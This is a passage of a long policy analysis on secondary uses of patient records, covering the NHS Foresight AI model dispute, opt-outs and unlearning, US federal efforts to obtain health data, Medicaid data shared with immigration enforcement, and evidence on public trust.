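Later events have weakened the claim about anonymity. NHS England soon agreed to check whether the project had followed data protection principles, which would be pointless if the law didn't apply. According to Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026), the Court of Appeal has since ruled, in a case about payment-card data, that data is personal if the data controller can identify someone from it, whether or not an attacker could. The case concerned a company's duty to keep data secure, so it doesn't settle the status of Foresight. But NHS England made the pseudonyms, so by the same reasoning the records would be personal data in its hands.

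The joint GP IT committee of the BMA and the RCGP wrote to NHS England in May 2025 to question whether the project was lawful. The committee was "very surprised and extremely concerned" to learn of the project, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. David Wrigley, deputy chair of the BMA's GP committee in England, said GPs had not known that data collected for COVID research was being used this way, and that it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct processes. The RCGP's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, worried about the data's use "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). Neither objected to AI itself. Hawthorne said it could improve care and reduce GPs' workload, but that a loss of trust would undermine those benefits.

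The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the ICO, the data protection regulator. NHS England told the doctors' magazine Pulse that it had agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it (*NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*).

NHS England said that GPs' representatives had reviewed the agreement, while the GPs said they knew nothing of Foresight. Both statements can be true. The Profession Advisory Group discussed the consortium's application in June 2020 and July 2021, but Foresight was not approved until December 2023. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO, says that the published minutes never mention the model. An approvals board at HDR UK's Data Science Centre had decided on new projects under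 the agreement. GPs' representatives therefore had a say on a programme of research into COVID and heart disease, but not on the later decision to train a generative model under it.

NHS England paused Foresight and also changed the approval process. It had already told the consortium to start no new projects under the agreement, and it sent those awaiting approval to its own advisers. According to medConfidential, the advisers declined to support most of them at a meeting on 12 June. If so, the consortium's board had been applying a looser standard than NHS England's. The advisers never considered Foresight, so we don't know whether they would have supported it.

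### Was it COVID-19 research?

Nobody disputes that the permission was limited to COVID-related research, but there is disagreement over whether that can include training a model of almost every kind of illness. Ellershaw's slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), say that the limit applied to the data and that the same agreement restricted the model and its predictions. The researchers' announcement, as published by the Biomedical Research Centre at University College London Hospitals, also says that the model was restricted to COVID-related research.

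The argument that a general model can count as COVID-19 research rests on how the researchers used it. COVID affects the heart, lungs, kidneys and brain, and the pandemic delayed treatment for many other diseases. A model that predicts what happens to patients after an infection needs records of their illnesses before and after it, as well as records of uninfected people for comparison. The team's test plan included forecasts for the 30 days after a COVID infection. In a passage of the 2026 preprint quoted by medConfidential, the researchers say they generated predictions for "direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes". On this view, a general method is no more of a problem than a general statistics package, because what matters is the question researchers use it to answer.

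The case against is that the model learned from over 10 billion events, most of which had nothing to do with the virus, and that what it learned would apply equally well to diabetes or cancer. The project's stated aims were just as broad. HDR UK's register entry says the work would exemplify a government mission to build "UK Sovereign foundation models", meaning general models that developers can adapt to many tasks. NHS England's case study lists expanding the uses beyond COVID-related research as a next step. "Indirect" outcomes could also include almost anything, since the pandemic affected nearly every part of the health service.

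The second reading is more persuasive about the training, although individual studies with the finished model may well have been COVID research. A team building a general forecasting model with no thought of COVID could apparently have trained it in almost the same way. A statistics package is a poor comparison for Foresight, which consists of patterns drawn from patients' records. If researchers had later used it to forecast cancer, they would have been indirectly using the pandemic data for cancer research.

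This is a judgement about the ordinary meaning of the permission, and a court might take a broader view of research relating to a pandemic. A clause in the agreement on whether researchers could train reusable models could have avoided the argument. NHS England's advisers seem to have learned this. According to medConfidential, when the advisers reviewed revised versions of eight of the consortium's other projects, they advised that published results should "flow from COVID-19 purposes" and that applicants should be open about any models each project would create.

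### The Information Commissioner's conclusion

medConfidential complained to the ICO in July 2025, when the ICO was already looking into a complaint from the BMA. medConfidential argued that the project was not COVID research and had bypassed the promised reviews, and that HDR UK had in effect been making a data controller's decisions. Whether the project was COVID research also affected patients' choices, because NHS England had set aside the National Data Opt-out for the pandemic. medConfidential accepted that this was proper, but the exception would not cover a project unrelated to COVID.

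The ICO does not appear to have published a conclusion. Its disclosure log entry *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows that in September 2025 the ICO answered a request for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight but withheld part of the material. medConfidential says the investigation report does not seem to be public either.

The only detailed account of the outcome comes from medConfidential, which was a party to the dispute. By its account, the ICO found that NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not, which removed the basis of the complaint against HDR UK. It also says the ICO found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules, but accepted that the project was COVID research because NHS England had accepted HDR UK's assurance that it was. If that is accurate, the ICO did not check for itself whether the project was COVID research, which was the central question.

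medConfidential argues that the preprint contradicts what HDR UK told the ICO. Part of its evidence is weak. The preprint tells people who want access to the data to write to an HDR UK address, but an office can handle applications without deciding them. The better evidence is that HDR UK's own board approved projects. Even so, the reported finding has a useful consequence. If NHS England was the controller, it had to make sure that each project stayed within the permission, and it could not leave that judgement to the researchers' institution.

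The government has since widened the permission for the GP data, but not to cover Foresight. New directions in February 2026 allow the same data to go to approved studies whose participants have given explicit consent (NHS England, 2026). Practices don't have to do anything, because NHS England already holds the records. According to NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026), one reason for the change was to spare practices individual requests. medConfidential describes this as tearing up the COVID-only promise. That is true of the promise as worded, but the patients concerned have at least agreed to be in a study. The directions also weaken the broad reading of the old permission, because if ministers needed a new legal instrument to share the data even with studies that had consent, it is hard to see how the old one covered a general model without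 it.

### Opting out of a model that already exists

Suppose Joan had no opt-out when the team trained Foresight and registers one now. NHS England can match her NHS number to her pseudonym and leave her out of the next dataset, but it can't find her data in the trained model to delete it. During training, each event in her history slightly changed many of the model's 243 million parameters, and events from millions of other patients changed the same parameters before and after, so no set of parameters corresponds to her alone.

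The sure way to remove Joan's data from the model is to retrain it without her. For Foresight this would take about four days on eight graphics processors, which is practical once a year but not every time someone opts out. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a faster method, in which developers split the records into separate parts, train a small model on each and combine the predictions. With 20 parts, removing Joan means retraining only the model whose part contains her records, which takes about five hours. But if 100 people spread across the parts opt out together, the chance that any given part contains none of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, so the developers would have to retrain nearly every model. Each small model also learns from fewer patients, which weakens its predictions most for rare diseases.

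Other methods adjust the trained model to cancel a record's influence without retraining. They are quicker, but it is hard to prove that they worked, because a model that no longer reproduces a patient's record in one test can still reveal information from it in another.

UK and EU data protection laws limit the rights to erasure and objection when exercising them would seriously impair research or when the research serves a public task. These limits apply to personal data, and whether a trained model counts as personal data depends on what someone could extract from it. In 2024, the EU's data protection authorities advised regulators to decide this case by case. medConfidential complained that Foresight's team had not assessed how it would show that the model contained no personal data. Without that assessment, NHS England can't tell patients whether the model still contains any of their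 data.

Keeping the model in one secure environment makes these problems easier to solve, because NHS England can still retrain or delete Foresight. It could do neither to copies on hospital computers. Programmes could also announce a training date in advance, apply every opt-out registered by then, and commit to retraining on a fixed schedule, so that patients would know how long an objection takes to have effect. Leaving Joan out before training takes almost no work, and losing one history among 57 million would make no noticeable difference to the forecasts.

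## New purposes for existing records and government access

Permission to use health records is usually given for a particular purpose, and officials often want to use the same records later for something else. GPs and NHS England disagreed about whether training Foresight counted as COVID-19 research. Since 2025, US officials have used or sought existing records to look for the causes of autism, investigate vaccines, check federal workers' insurance claims and find immigrants to deport.

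Under the principle of purpose limitation, an organisation that collects data for one purpose should not use them for an incompatible one. European data protection law treats further scientific research as compatible with almost any original purpose, provided the researchers have suitable safeguards. UK law does not automatically treat research as compatible if it supports decisions about particular people, unless it is approved medical research.

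A record's purpose can change in several ways. The Medicaid claims of Daniel Lopez, the imaginary boy with autism and epilepsy, exist so that the programme can pay for his care.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The question | CMS uses his claims to study how many autistic children also have epilepsy |
| The user | CMS lets NIH's researchers study his claims |
| The effect on him | Immigration officers use his address to find his father |

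Researchers studying 100,000 children don't need to know who the children are, and their results would be almost the same without any one child. An immigration officer's search, however, needs a name or an address. Officials who ask for names for work they describe as research therefore ought to explain why they need them.

### The Privacy Act and "routine use"

The Privacy Act of 1974 covers records that US federal agencies look up by a person's name or number. An agency needs the person's written consent to disclose such a record, unless one of the Act's exceptions applies. One exception is for a "routine use", which the Act defines as a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record.

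Each agency writes its own list of routine uses and must publish it and give the public 30 days to comment, but it doesn't need approval from Congress or a court. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, published such a list in June 2026 for a planned database of health insurance claims. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Personnel Management's Request to Collect Claims Data* (2026), OPM may disclose records to contractors when it "determines that it is necessary to accomplish an agency function", which would cover almost anything OPM hires a company to do.

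Courts sometimes enforce the compatibility requirement. In 1989, a federal appeals court ruled against the Navy, which had sent a reservist's criminal investigation file to his civilian employer and called this a routine use. The court required a real connection between the reason for collecting a record and the reason for disclosing it.

Under a separate exception for law enforcement, the head of an agency can request a record in writing for a lawful investigation, even if the new purpose isn't compatible with the original one. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so a nurse working in the US on a temporary visa has no rights under it. The Act may not cover an agency that holds records without names and selects patients by diagnosis.

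### The autism registry dispute

On 21 April 2025, Bhattacharya presented NIH's planned data platform to the agency's advisers and said one use would be "developing national disease registries, including a new one for autism". Five days earlier, Kennedy had said that children with autism would never pay taxes or hold a job, though he later said he meant the most severely affected. Many autistic people were alarmed that his department might keep a list of them. By 25 April, an HHS official was denying that the department was creating an autism registry.

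On 7 May, HHS announced the agreement between NIH and CMS. Fierce Healthcare noted that the department had backed away from an autism database only two weeks earlier. The agreement started with Medicare and Medicaid enrollees with an autism diagnosis. The two programmes cover about 36 per cent of Americans, according to WBHM's *RFK Jr. says autism database will use Medicare and Medicaid info*. HHS (2025) promised to link data "in a manner consistent with applicable privacy laws", but those laws permit so much that the promise rules out less than it seems to.

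About 80 disability, civil rights and health organisations and professionals wrote to Kennedy on 12 May. In the letter, published by the Autistic Self Advocacy Network (2025), they accepted that research on linked data can help autistic people. They also recalled that American governments had once tracked disabled people to eliminate disability, and cited the thousands of sterilisations in California. They asked HHS to limit the data to a specific purpose, obtain consent before using identifiable information for anything beyond delivering services, and assess the privacy risks before starting. They warned that without protections, people might avoid research, services or even being open about their autism.

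Their complaint about secrecy was fair. HHS announced the data sharing before it explained which data it would collect, how it would remove names or who would have access. NCATS has since described its access rules in some detail, but autistic people had no chance to influence the plan before its launch.

In a September letter published by his office, Senator Luján asked whether HHS would notify people, how long HHS would keep their data and who could see it. He called for an independent board that included autistic people, and for HHS to publish its data sources, agreements, retention periods and algorithms. HHS could do all of this without harming any study. He also wanted to exclude everyone who had not agreed in advance, arguing that federal health databases and registries are typically voluntary. That isn't true of Medicare claims, and state laws require hospitals to report cancer cases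 to registries. An opt-out would have been a better demand because it biases results much less than requiring prior consent.

### The case for a registry

Some researchers would welcome an autism registry. Researchers used Denmark's national register to estimate how much of the rise in recorded autism came from changes in diagnosis and reporting. This would have been much harder with claims data alone, which don't show how a doctor reached the diagnosis. A registry can also record how much support people need, follow children into adulthood and help researchers recruit for trials. N3C's rules forbid contact with patients, so researchers couldn't use it to recruit for trials or ask autistic adults whether a treatment had helped.

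Registries can also help the people on them. New Jersey requires doctors to report autistic children to a state registry, which puts their families in touch with local services. Parents who object can have their child registered without a name. The registry has a clear purpose and benefits families, neither of which was evident in the federal plan of April 2025.

### What would make the denial true?

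HHS's denial is true only if nobody maintains a list of autistic people. This depends on how the platform works, whatever HHS calls it.

| Feature | Autism registry | Platform without a registry |
|---|---|---|
| List of autistic people | Kept and updated | Assembled for each study, then deleted |
| Patient codes | The same in every study | Different in each study |
| Names | Staff can look them up | Nobody at the agency can |
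| Contact with patients | Possible | Impossible |

The software can easily give patients a different code in each study by running their permanent code and a secret key for the study through a hash function. Daniel might be "4be1" in a study of epilepsy and "c07d" in a study of sleep, and the two teams couldn't use the codes to combine their data on him.

The N3C design is not a registry by most of these tests. Hospitals keep the names, and each approved project would get its own workspace for at most three years. But the platform would keep a permanent index with one entry per person and a store of reusable phenotypes. Someone with authority over both could produce a list of autistic patients, without their names, and update it every month by rerunning the query. Unless NIH deletes old workspaces and makes such queries technically impossible, the denial will stay true only as long as NIH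 chooses not to produce such a list.

CMS poses a greater risk than NIH because it already holds identifying details and diagnoses for people on Medicaid. It could use a single query to list most Medicaid enrollees with an autism diagnosis, regardless of what NIH builds.

### Identifiable records from state exchanges

While NIH was designing a platform without names, Kennedy's advisers were pursuing records that include patients' names. Nearly every state has at least one health information exchange, which emergency room doctors can use to see almost anyone's medical history. In *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans' Medical Records for Clues*, Seitz and Tahir (2026) reported that federal officials had met the exchanges' leaders several times over the previous year. Seven people who took part in the talks or knew of them said officials had asked how the records could be used for vaccine research.

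The exchanges made the most detailed proposal. In October 2025, they offered HHS round-the-clock data on opioids and chronic disease within a year, and data from the medical records of 90 per cent of the population by 2028. The government would pay them $3 per person a year, or roughly $900 million a year for that many people. In their slides, they proposed to remove identifying details "where appropriate", but did not specify who would decide when it was appropriate.

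The slides also advised officials to tell the public that this was "not a new database" but a federated model. That is only partly accurate. The federal government might not hold a central database, but each exchange would collect records from hospitals, pharmacies, insurers and social services and link them through a patient index. The data would serve "all HHS missions", which is so broad that it hardly limits their use.

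CyncHealth, Nebraska's exchange, was the most willing partner. In December 2025, the CDC gave Nebraska's health department $18.7 million for laboratory and data work, more than any other state received. That is about $9 per resident, compared with about 27 cents in California. Within weeks, the department awarded CyncHealth contracts worth $13.6 million. CyncHealth says it kept $2.4 million and passed the rest to other states and suppliers. Its chief executive, Jaime Bland, left in December and later joined the MAHA Institute, a think tank founded by allies of Kennedy and President Trump.

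The purpose of the money is unclear to people outside the project. A former CDC official told Seitz and Tahir that CyncHealth was to supply data for Kennedy's work on vaccines and autism. CyncHealth's spokesperson said the project was not specific to autism and was a "proof-of-concept" rather than research. Whether the project counts as research matters because HIPAA sets fewer conditions for public health work than for research. CyncHealth did not answer questions about whether it removes patients' identities.

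Kennedy argues that American record systems are "broken", that the federal government has too little access to them, and that it needs medical records to investigate autism, vaccine safety and chronic disease. He is right that the records are fragmented, and an exchange could connect a vaccination at one clinic with a later seizure at a hospital across the state. Bland adds that population statistics obscure individual cases, and describes a woman who had a seizure after an HPV vaccine. Researchers could investigate such cases by using tokens instead of names to link records.

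Daniel Jernigan, a former senior CDC official, said he had suggested that Kennedy's team work with outside researchers to study the huge de-identified databases kept by companies that make electronic health record systems. He said Kennedy didn't seem interested. In July 2025, two of Kennedy's advisers instead went to the CDC's headquarters to download millions of identifiable, decades-old records from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, the agency's system for investigating complications from vaccines. This choice is hard to explain on scientific grounds, since the companies' databases were larger and probably newer, although investigators sometimes need to go back to a patient's chart to confirm a diagnosis.

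Jernigan also doubted that the government had much legal authority to take records from exchanges. He doubted that the records would settle the question either, since they contain only what a doctor entered during a visit. Most exchanges have contracts with hospitals that limit who may see the data. Craig Behm, who runs Maryland's exchange, said that sharing records for vaccine research would need approval from hospitals, state leaders and research boards. His organisation declined. Indiana's exchange was still considering the idea in June 2026 and had shared nothing new. Its chief executive, John Kansky, saw value in using exchanges for public health but wished HHS had chosen a less divisive subject than vaccines.

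Exchanges have good reason to want the limits in writing. Every state runs a prescription monitoring programme, which logs who has collected controlled drugs such as opioids. Oliva, the law professor, writes in Techdirt that federal investigators can often get these logs with a subpoena they issue themselves, without a judge's approval. The programmes have grown beyond opioids and now share data across state lines. She warns that this exposes patients who travel for reproductive or gender-affirming care.

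Kennedy said in May 2026 that he had "a whole pipeline of studies" for the coming year. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that, by August, his research had produced no evidence that vaccines cause autism. The administration was nevertheless carrying out the president's order to change the childhood vaccine schedule, without waiting for the research that was supposed to inform the policy. HHS doesn't appear to have announced agreements with any other exchange since June. Its vaccine-injury programme, launched in October, should give it another source of data.

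### Federal workers' insurance claims

OPM's plan covers more than eight million federal workers, retirees and family members. Their 65 insurers would regularly send OPM members' names, addresses, diagnoses, prescriptions and payments, according to KFF Health News' *Trump's Personnel Agency Says It Will Remove Some Identifying Info*. Many of the retirees also have Medicare, and OPM wants those records too. It says it mainly wants the data to manage the cost of the insurance plans, roughly $80 billion a year, and to find fraud.

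The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has wanted a database like this since at least 2010. An earlier one relied on insurers to contribute voluntarily, and some never did. In 2019, insurers were close to agreeing to provide de-identified claims. Around 2021, OPM replaced the database and deleted the data it had collected. The Congressional Research Service traces the present plan to a privacy assessment of October 2025, in which OPM wrote that it needed identifiable records to follow each person over time. Records that use tokens in place of identifying details can usually be linked over time too.

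OPM added protections in a new notice after its first, published in December 2025, drew criticism. Insurers will send identifiable claims to OPM's inspector general, an internal watchdog, who will remove everything that directly identifies a patient except the insurance member number. OPM's technical staff will then receive a copy and replace the member number with a new code before analysts see the data. John Hatton of the National Active and Retired Federal Employees Association called the new notice "a big improvement", though he wanted clearer limits on access to the data.

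The member number is the main privacy weakness. Matt Fisher, a health privacy lawyer, notes that it can identify a person and that the arrangement depends on trusting OPM's internal controls. If the inspector general replaced the number before passing the data on, nobody else at OPM could use it to trace a patient. OPM has instead kept the right to re-identify the records.

Pseudonyms also offer less protection against an employer than against a stranger. An analyst might see a claim for a birth in Omaha in March, by a woman born in 1988. If personnel files show that only one federal employee there was born that year and took maternity leave that month, the analyst knows who she is and can read the rest of her claims. Unions and federal workers are uneasy partly because the administration has laid off tens of thousands of people, and they say some of those layoffs were political retribution.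 OPM has not announced any plan to use claims in decisions about jobs. But its general counsel, Kurt Dykstra, confirmed that analysts could refer suspicious patterns for investigation, and that enrollees as well as doctors might be responsible for them. The same database would therefore be used to compare insurance plans and to investigate individuals, and these two uses need very different protections.

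It isn't clear that OPM has the legal power to collect the claims. By law, it must make "a continuing study" of the insurance programme, and it may demand "reasonable reports" from insurers and "examine" their records. The insurers' trade body argues that this doesn't entitle OPM to a copy of every claim. The Congressional Research Service takes no side, but notes that Congress gave the labour secretary power to require "any information or data" from private employers' health plans. Congress could have given OPM a similarly broad power, so the insurers seem to have the better reading. HIPAA's exception for health oversight also requires the oversight to be authorised by law, so if OPM lost the argument over its legal power, it would probably lose the one over HIPAA too. According to My Federal Retirement, the American Federation of Government Employees has pointed to insurers, including CVS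 Health, that questioned whether the plan complies with HIPAA.

KFF Health News' *Democrats Demand Trump Administration Halt Plan To Collect Federal Workers' Health Data* reports that Democratic lawmakers demanded that OPM drop the plan. OPM went ahead, and its June notice allowed it to begin collecting any time after 24 July 2026. On 11 August, the Congressional Research Service still could not tell whether insurers were sending the data.

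### Medicaid data and immigration enforcement

For years, the government told immigrants that it would not use their enrolment in Medicaid to deport them. From at least 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, had a policy of not using the programme's data for enforcement. CMS told patients on its website that it used their information only to run its health programmes. Most people who are in the country illegally can't get full Medicaid, but it pays for their emergency care and some states cover more.

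In June 2025, CMS began giving ICE data on Medicaid patients. On 9 July, the two agencies signed an agreement that gave ICE direct access to a CMS data repository, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. The agreement covered nearly 80 million people, most of them citizens. Fortune (2026) describes a report that ELITE, a tool made by Palantir, used Medicaid data to map people whom ICE might arrest and to give each address a "confidence score". The score is a prediction of where someone lives, based on an address they may have given to get treatment.

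A group of states led by California had sued on 1 July. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the use of their data on 12 August. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), he wrote that nothing seemed "categorically unlawful" about sharing the data. But an agency that abandons a policy people rely on must first weigh the consequences and explain its reasons, and he found no sign that HHS or Homeland Security had done so. They had not considered giving ICE only addresses instead of all patients' private medical information.

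The agencies then put their reasons in writing, and on 29 December Chhabria let part of the sharing resume. The new order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California covered 22 states and allowed CMS to share the immigration status, address, phone number, birth date and Medicaid number of people in the country unlawfully. A long-standing statute requires agencies to give Homeland Security information on the identity and location of non-citizens when it asks. The judge found that neither the Privacy Act nor HIPAA prevented the sharing, because both have exceptions for law enforcement. He kept the ban on sharing medical details and data about citizens or permanent residents, since the agencies couldn't explain what other data they wanted or why.

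CMS broke the limits in this compromise almost at once. The compromise was workable on paper, since ICE could not use Daniel's record to find his father if Daniel is a citizen. But on 7 January 2026, CMS sent ICE a dataset on millions of people that included legal residents, and another file on refugees in Minnesota included US citizens. ICE passed the larger dataset to Palantir, according to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026).

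The states asked the court in March to enforce its order. At a hearing on 30 April, the government agreed to stop using their data for the time being, as Adlin (2026) reports in *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*. Chhabria formally paused the sharing in late May. CMS then mistakenly sent ICE the same dataset again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted the file, but a day later found that half a dozen users still had copies from January. An ICE official told the court it was technically difficult to be sure no other copies existed. Officials had shared the file with Palantir in a Microsoft Teams chat. Palantir says the data have been purged and that it does not use customers' data for its own purposes.

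This was a failure of basic data handling. Files containing names left the system that held them, and nobody could say where every copy was. A secure environment with output checking is meant to prevent that, but such controls don't apply when one agency sends another a file.

On 3 September, Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have data on immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. The government had sought data on nearly everyone without permanent status. He was also sceptical about giving ICE data on people with other temporary protection, such as those who arrived as children, and told the two sides to agree on limits. This ruling, the latest reported, protects only people in the 22 states, so it does not cover someone on Medicaid in Texas. In a separate case in New York, a judge refused to stop HHS from sharing aid recipients'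 information with Homeland Security and other agencies because the charities that sued had not shown irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

A similar dispute arose in England over a formal agreement that, from 2017, let the Home Office obtain patients' addresses from NHS Digital to trace people for immigration enforcement. As in the United States, officials wanted contact details rather than diagnoses. MPs and doctors objected, and the government abandoned the agreement in 2018.

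### How long a promise lasts

CMS's promise to immigrants was only a policy, which a new administration could reverse without Congress. Chhabria noted in August 2025 that the statutes on sharing with Homeland Security made it unclear whether CMS could have kept the policy if that department objected. Patients had no way to know this when they filled in the form.

The same weakness affects research programmes. NCATS's assurance that there is "no back door" into N3C describes its current rules, which later officials could change. Contracts offer somewhat stronger protection. Maryland's exchange could refuse HHS because its agreements with hospitals didn't allow the sharing, and it couldn't change them without the hospitals' consent.

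A statute is harder to reverse than a statement on a web page. In 2016, Congress barred NIH-funded researchers from disclosing identifiable, sensitive information about the people they study, even in court proceedings. The ban gives much better protection than a web page, although it allows disclosures that other laws require. Congress can also remove such protections. In 1942, it lifted the confidentiality of census records for the duration of the war, and the Census Bureau later gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington.

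If hospitals keep patients' names and street addresses, N3C can't hand them to ICE, whoever is in office. The risk of such a handover is a much stronger argument for federated analysis, or for removing identifiers at the hospital, than the fear of hackers alone. It is also a reason not to let HHS collect identifiable records from exchanges, even if the officials who ask for them now want them only for research.

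### Did people avoid care?

The Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026) argues that people reasonably expect a health programme to use their information for their care and otherwise keep it private. If they stop believing this, some may avoid the programme. Bangor Daily News (2026) reported that immigrants, including those in the country legally, now have to weigh health cover against the risk of making a relative easier to find. The Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency* warns that citizens in immigrant families may also avoid care. Judge Chhabria accepted the states' evidence that the policy threatened to disrupt Medicaid.

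These are predictions, and nobody appears to have measured how many people avoided care because of the data sharing itself, but earlier research makes them plausible. The economist Tara Watson found in 2014 that tougher immigration enforcement had reduced Medicaid enrolment among the children of non-citizens, even when the children were citizens. In a 2018 survey by the Urban Institute, about one in seven adults in immigrant families said they or a relative had avoided public benefits for fear of harming their chances of a green card.

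Researchers could compare enrolment and clinic visits in the 22 states with those elsewhere, before and after June 2025, but the results would be hard to interpret because immigration raids increased over the same period and many patients won't know whether a court order protects them. A fall in visits would still be worth finding, since it would also distort the data that NIH wants to study. Suppose 3 per cent of 100,000 children in immigrant families are autistic and doctors would normally diagnose 70 per cent of them, or 2,100. If a fifth of the families stop seeing doctors before a diagnosis, the records will include only 1,680. An analyst unaware of the missed visits could conclude that autism had become a fifth less common in these families, when 420 more autistic children had gone without a diagnosis.

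## Public and professional reception

There is plenty of evidence on how patients and doctors have received these programmes, but nobody has measured how far data sharing has kept people away from care. Reports of "public trust" tend to mix up what people tell pollsters, what they do about their own records, and what organised groups do, and these can differ widely. In May 2026, 27 per cent of UK adults surveyed said they had opted out of sharing their health data, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, but the official opt-out rate in England was 5.62 per cent.

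### What people tell pollsters

The survey covered a nationally representative sample of 1,279 people aged 16 and over. Support depended on the purpose and on who would work with the NHS:

| Use or partner | Share who support it |
|---|---|
| Research | 45% |
| Planning services | 43% |
| Developing AI and digital tools | 35% |
| Partnership with research organisations | 47% |
| Partnership with drug companies | 42% |
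| Partnership with technology companies | 35% |

None of these uses has majority support, although people who don't support a use may have no view on it rather than oppose it. When asked a more general question, 89 per cent said they were comfortable with the use of their own data, but 49 per cent said it depended on the situation. Someone could therefore quote the survey accurately to suggest that support is high (89 per cent) or low (35 per cent).

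Confidence in the security of the data fell from 58 per cent in July 2025 to 52 per cent in the later survey. The UK Biobank listings had appeared on a Chinese marketplace a month before that survey, which may partly explain the fall.

Americans also distinguish between uses. In an experiment published in 2013, David Grande and colleagues asked more than 3,000 US adults to rate imaginary uses of health records. The purpose (research, improving care or marketing) affected the ratings about twice as much as the user (a university hospital, a company or a public health department). In a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 US adults in December 2022, 37 per cent expected AI in health care to make patients' records less secure, while 22 per cent expected it to make them more secure. Both studies came before Kennedy took office, so they can't show what Americans think of his plans.

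Learning about the rules doesn't necessarily make people more supportive. medConfidential's *GPDOO numbers* (2026) cites surveys in which people heard a neutral description of the current system. The share who then said they would opt out rose from about 40 per cent in 2014 to nearly 50 per cent in 2025. medConfidential campaigns for patients' right to opt out, and saying one would opt out takes much less effort than doing it. Still, the figures suggest that a publicity campaign may not reduce opt-outs.

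### What juries concluded after hearing evidence

A citizens' jury gives a small group of people several days to question experts and discuss a problem before voting. Mary Tully and colleagues ran two in the north of England, each with 17 members, and published the results in 2018. By the end, 33 of the 34 jurors supported using patient records for research. Of these, 24 wanted an opt-out, six wanted researchers to ask for consent first, and three wanted every record to be available. Seventeen jurors had become more willing to share records for public benefit, while six had come to favour more control for patients.

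In 2021, three more juries compared schemes that the NHS had introduced during the pandemic. Jurors trusted OpenSAFELY the most, largely because researchers can't see the raw records and its logs are public. They also wanted an independent body to help decide how long such schemes should continue.

Citizens' juries provide better evidence than polls do of what people would accept if they understood the details. They are weaker evidence of how the public will react to a real programme, because most patients will hear about it from a headline or a leaflet rather than spend three days with expert witnesses.

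### care.data and the 2021 GP collection

In 2013, NHS England announced care.data, its first attempt to build a national collection of GP records. The plan was to extract coded records from every practice and link them to hospital data. In January 2014, the NHS sent 26.5 million households a leaflet that didn't name the programme or include an opt-out form. In a BBC poll, fewer than a third of adults remembered receiving the leaflet.

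The following month, newspapers reported that the NHS had supplied hospital records to a society of actuaries, whose members work in insurance. NHS England postponed care.data, first by six months. It also emerged that the NHS had not acted on about 700,000 patients' objections to data sharing. The government closed the programme in July 2016. By then, about 1.46 million patients had an opt-out on their GP record, according to medConfidential.

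The government tried again on 12 May 2021 with General Practice Data for Planning and Research. Collection was due to start on 1 July, which gave patients seven weeks to learn of it and object. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, counted 1,339,862 new National Data Opt-outs between the end of May and the end of June, which raised the opt-out rate from 2.77 to 4.97 per cent. Ministers moved the start to September, then dropped that date in July and promised not to begin until the NHS could delete the data of people who opted out later, had cleared a backlog of objections, had a secure environment ready and had told the public more about the scheme.

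Many who opted out had probably chosen the wrong opt-out, because the NHS displayed the national opt-out more prominently than the Type 1 opt-out for GP records. According to medConfidential, the Type 1 rate rose by only about a quarter. Patients had to return a paper form to their GP for the Type 1 opt-out and use a website or app for the national one, so the difference reflects convenience as well as preference.

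Between these two schemes, the NHS collected GP records for COVID-19 research with much less protest. That collection had a narrow purpose and took place during an obvious emergency, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference was due to the narrow purpose alone.

### What the opt-out figures show

| Date | National Data Opt-out | GP-record (Type 1) opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 2.2% | 2.6% |
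| May 2021 | 2.77% | |
| June 2021 | 4.97% | |
| November 2021 | 5.39% | |
| November 2024 | 5.40% | |
| March 2025 | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| May 2026 | 5.62% | |

The 2016 and 2025 figures come from medConfidential, those for 2021 from Tazare and colleagues, the 2024 figure from NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* and the latest from Understanding Patient Data. The opt-out rate jumped in 2021, when the government announced the GP scheme, and did not fall after ministers postponed it. An opt-out stays in force until the patient cancels it, and few people who have lost trust in a programme will return to a website to opt back in.

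At the end of June 2021, the opt-out rate was 5.5 per cent among women and 4.4 per cent among men. By age, it was highest among people in their thirties, at 6.4 per cent. By area, it ranged from 2.3 per cent in Doncaster to 11.4 per cent in Oldham. Tazare and colleagues found no clear link with deprivation. In their example, a study of a rare cancer has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in the cancer's rate if nobody opts out. That chance would fall to 78 per cent if 5 per cent of people opted out at random, and to 71 per cent if 20 per cent did.

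Many people wrongly believe they have already opted out. If the NHS wrote to every patient to explain the choice, some would presumably discover the mistake and opt out. Writing to them would still be fairer, since a system that relies on patients' confusion doesn't have their permission in any meaningful sense.

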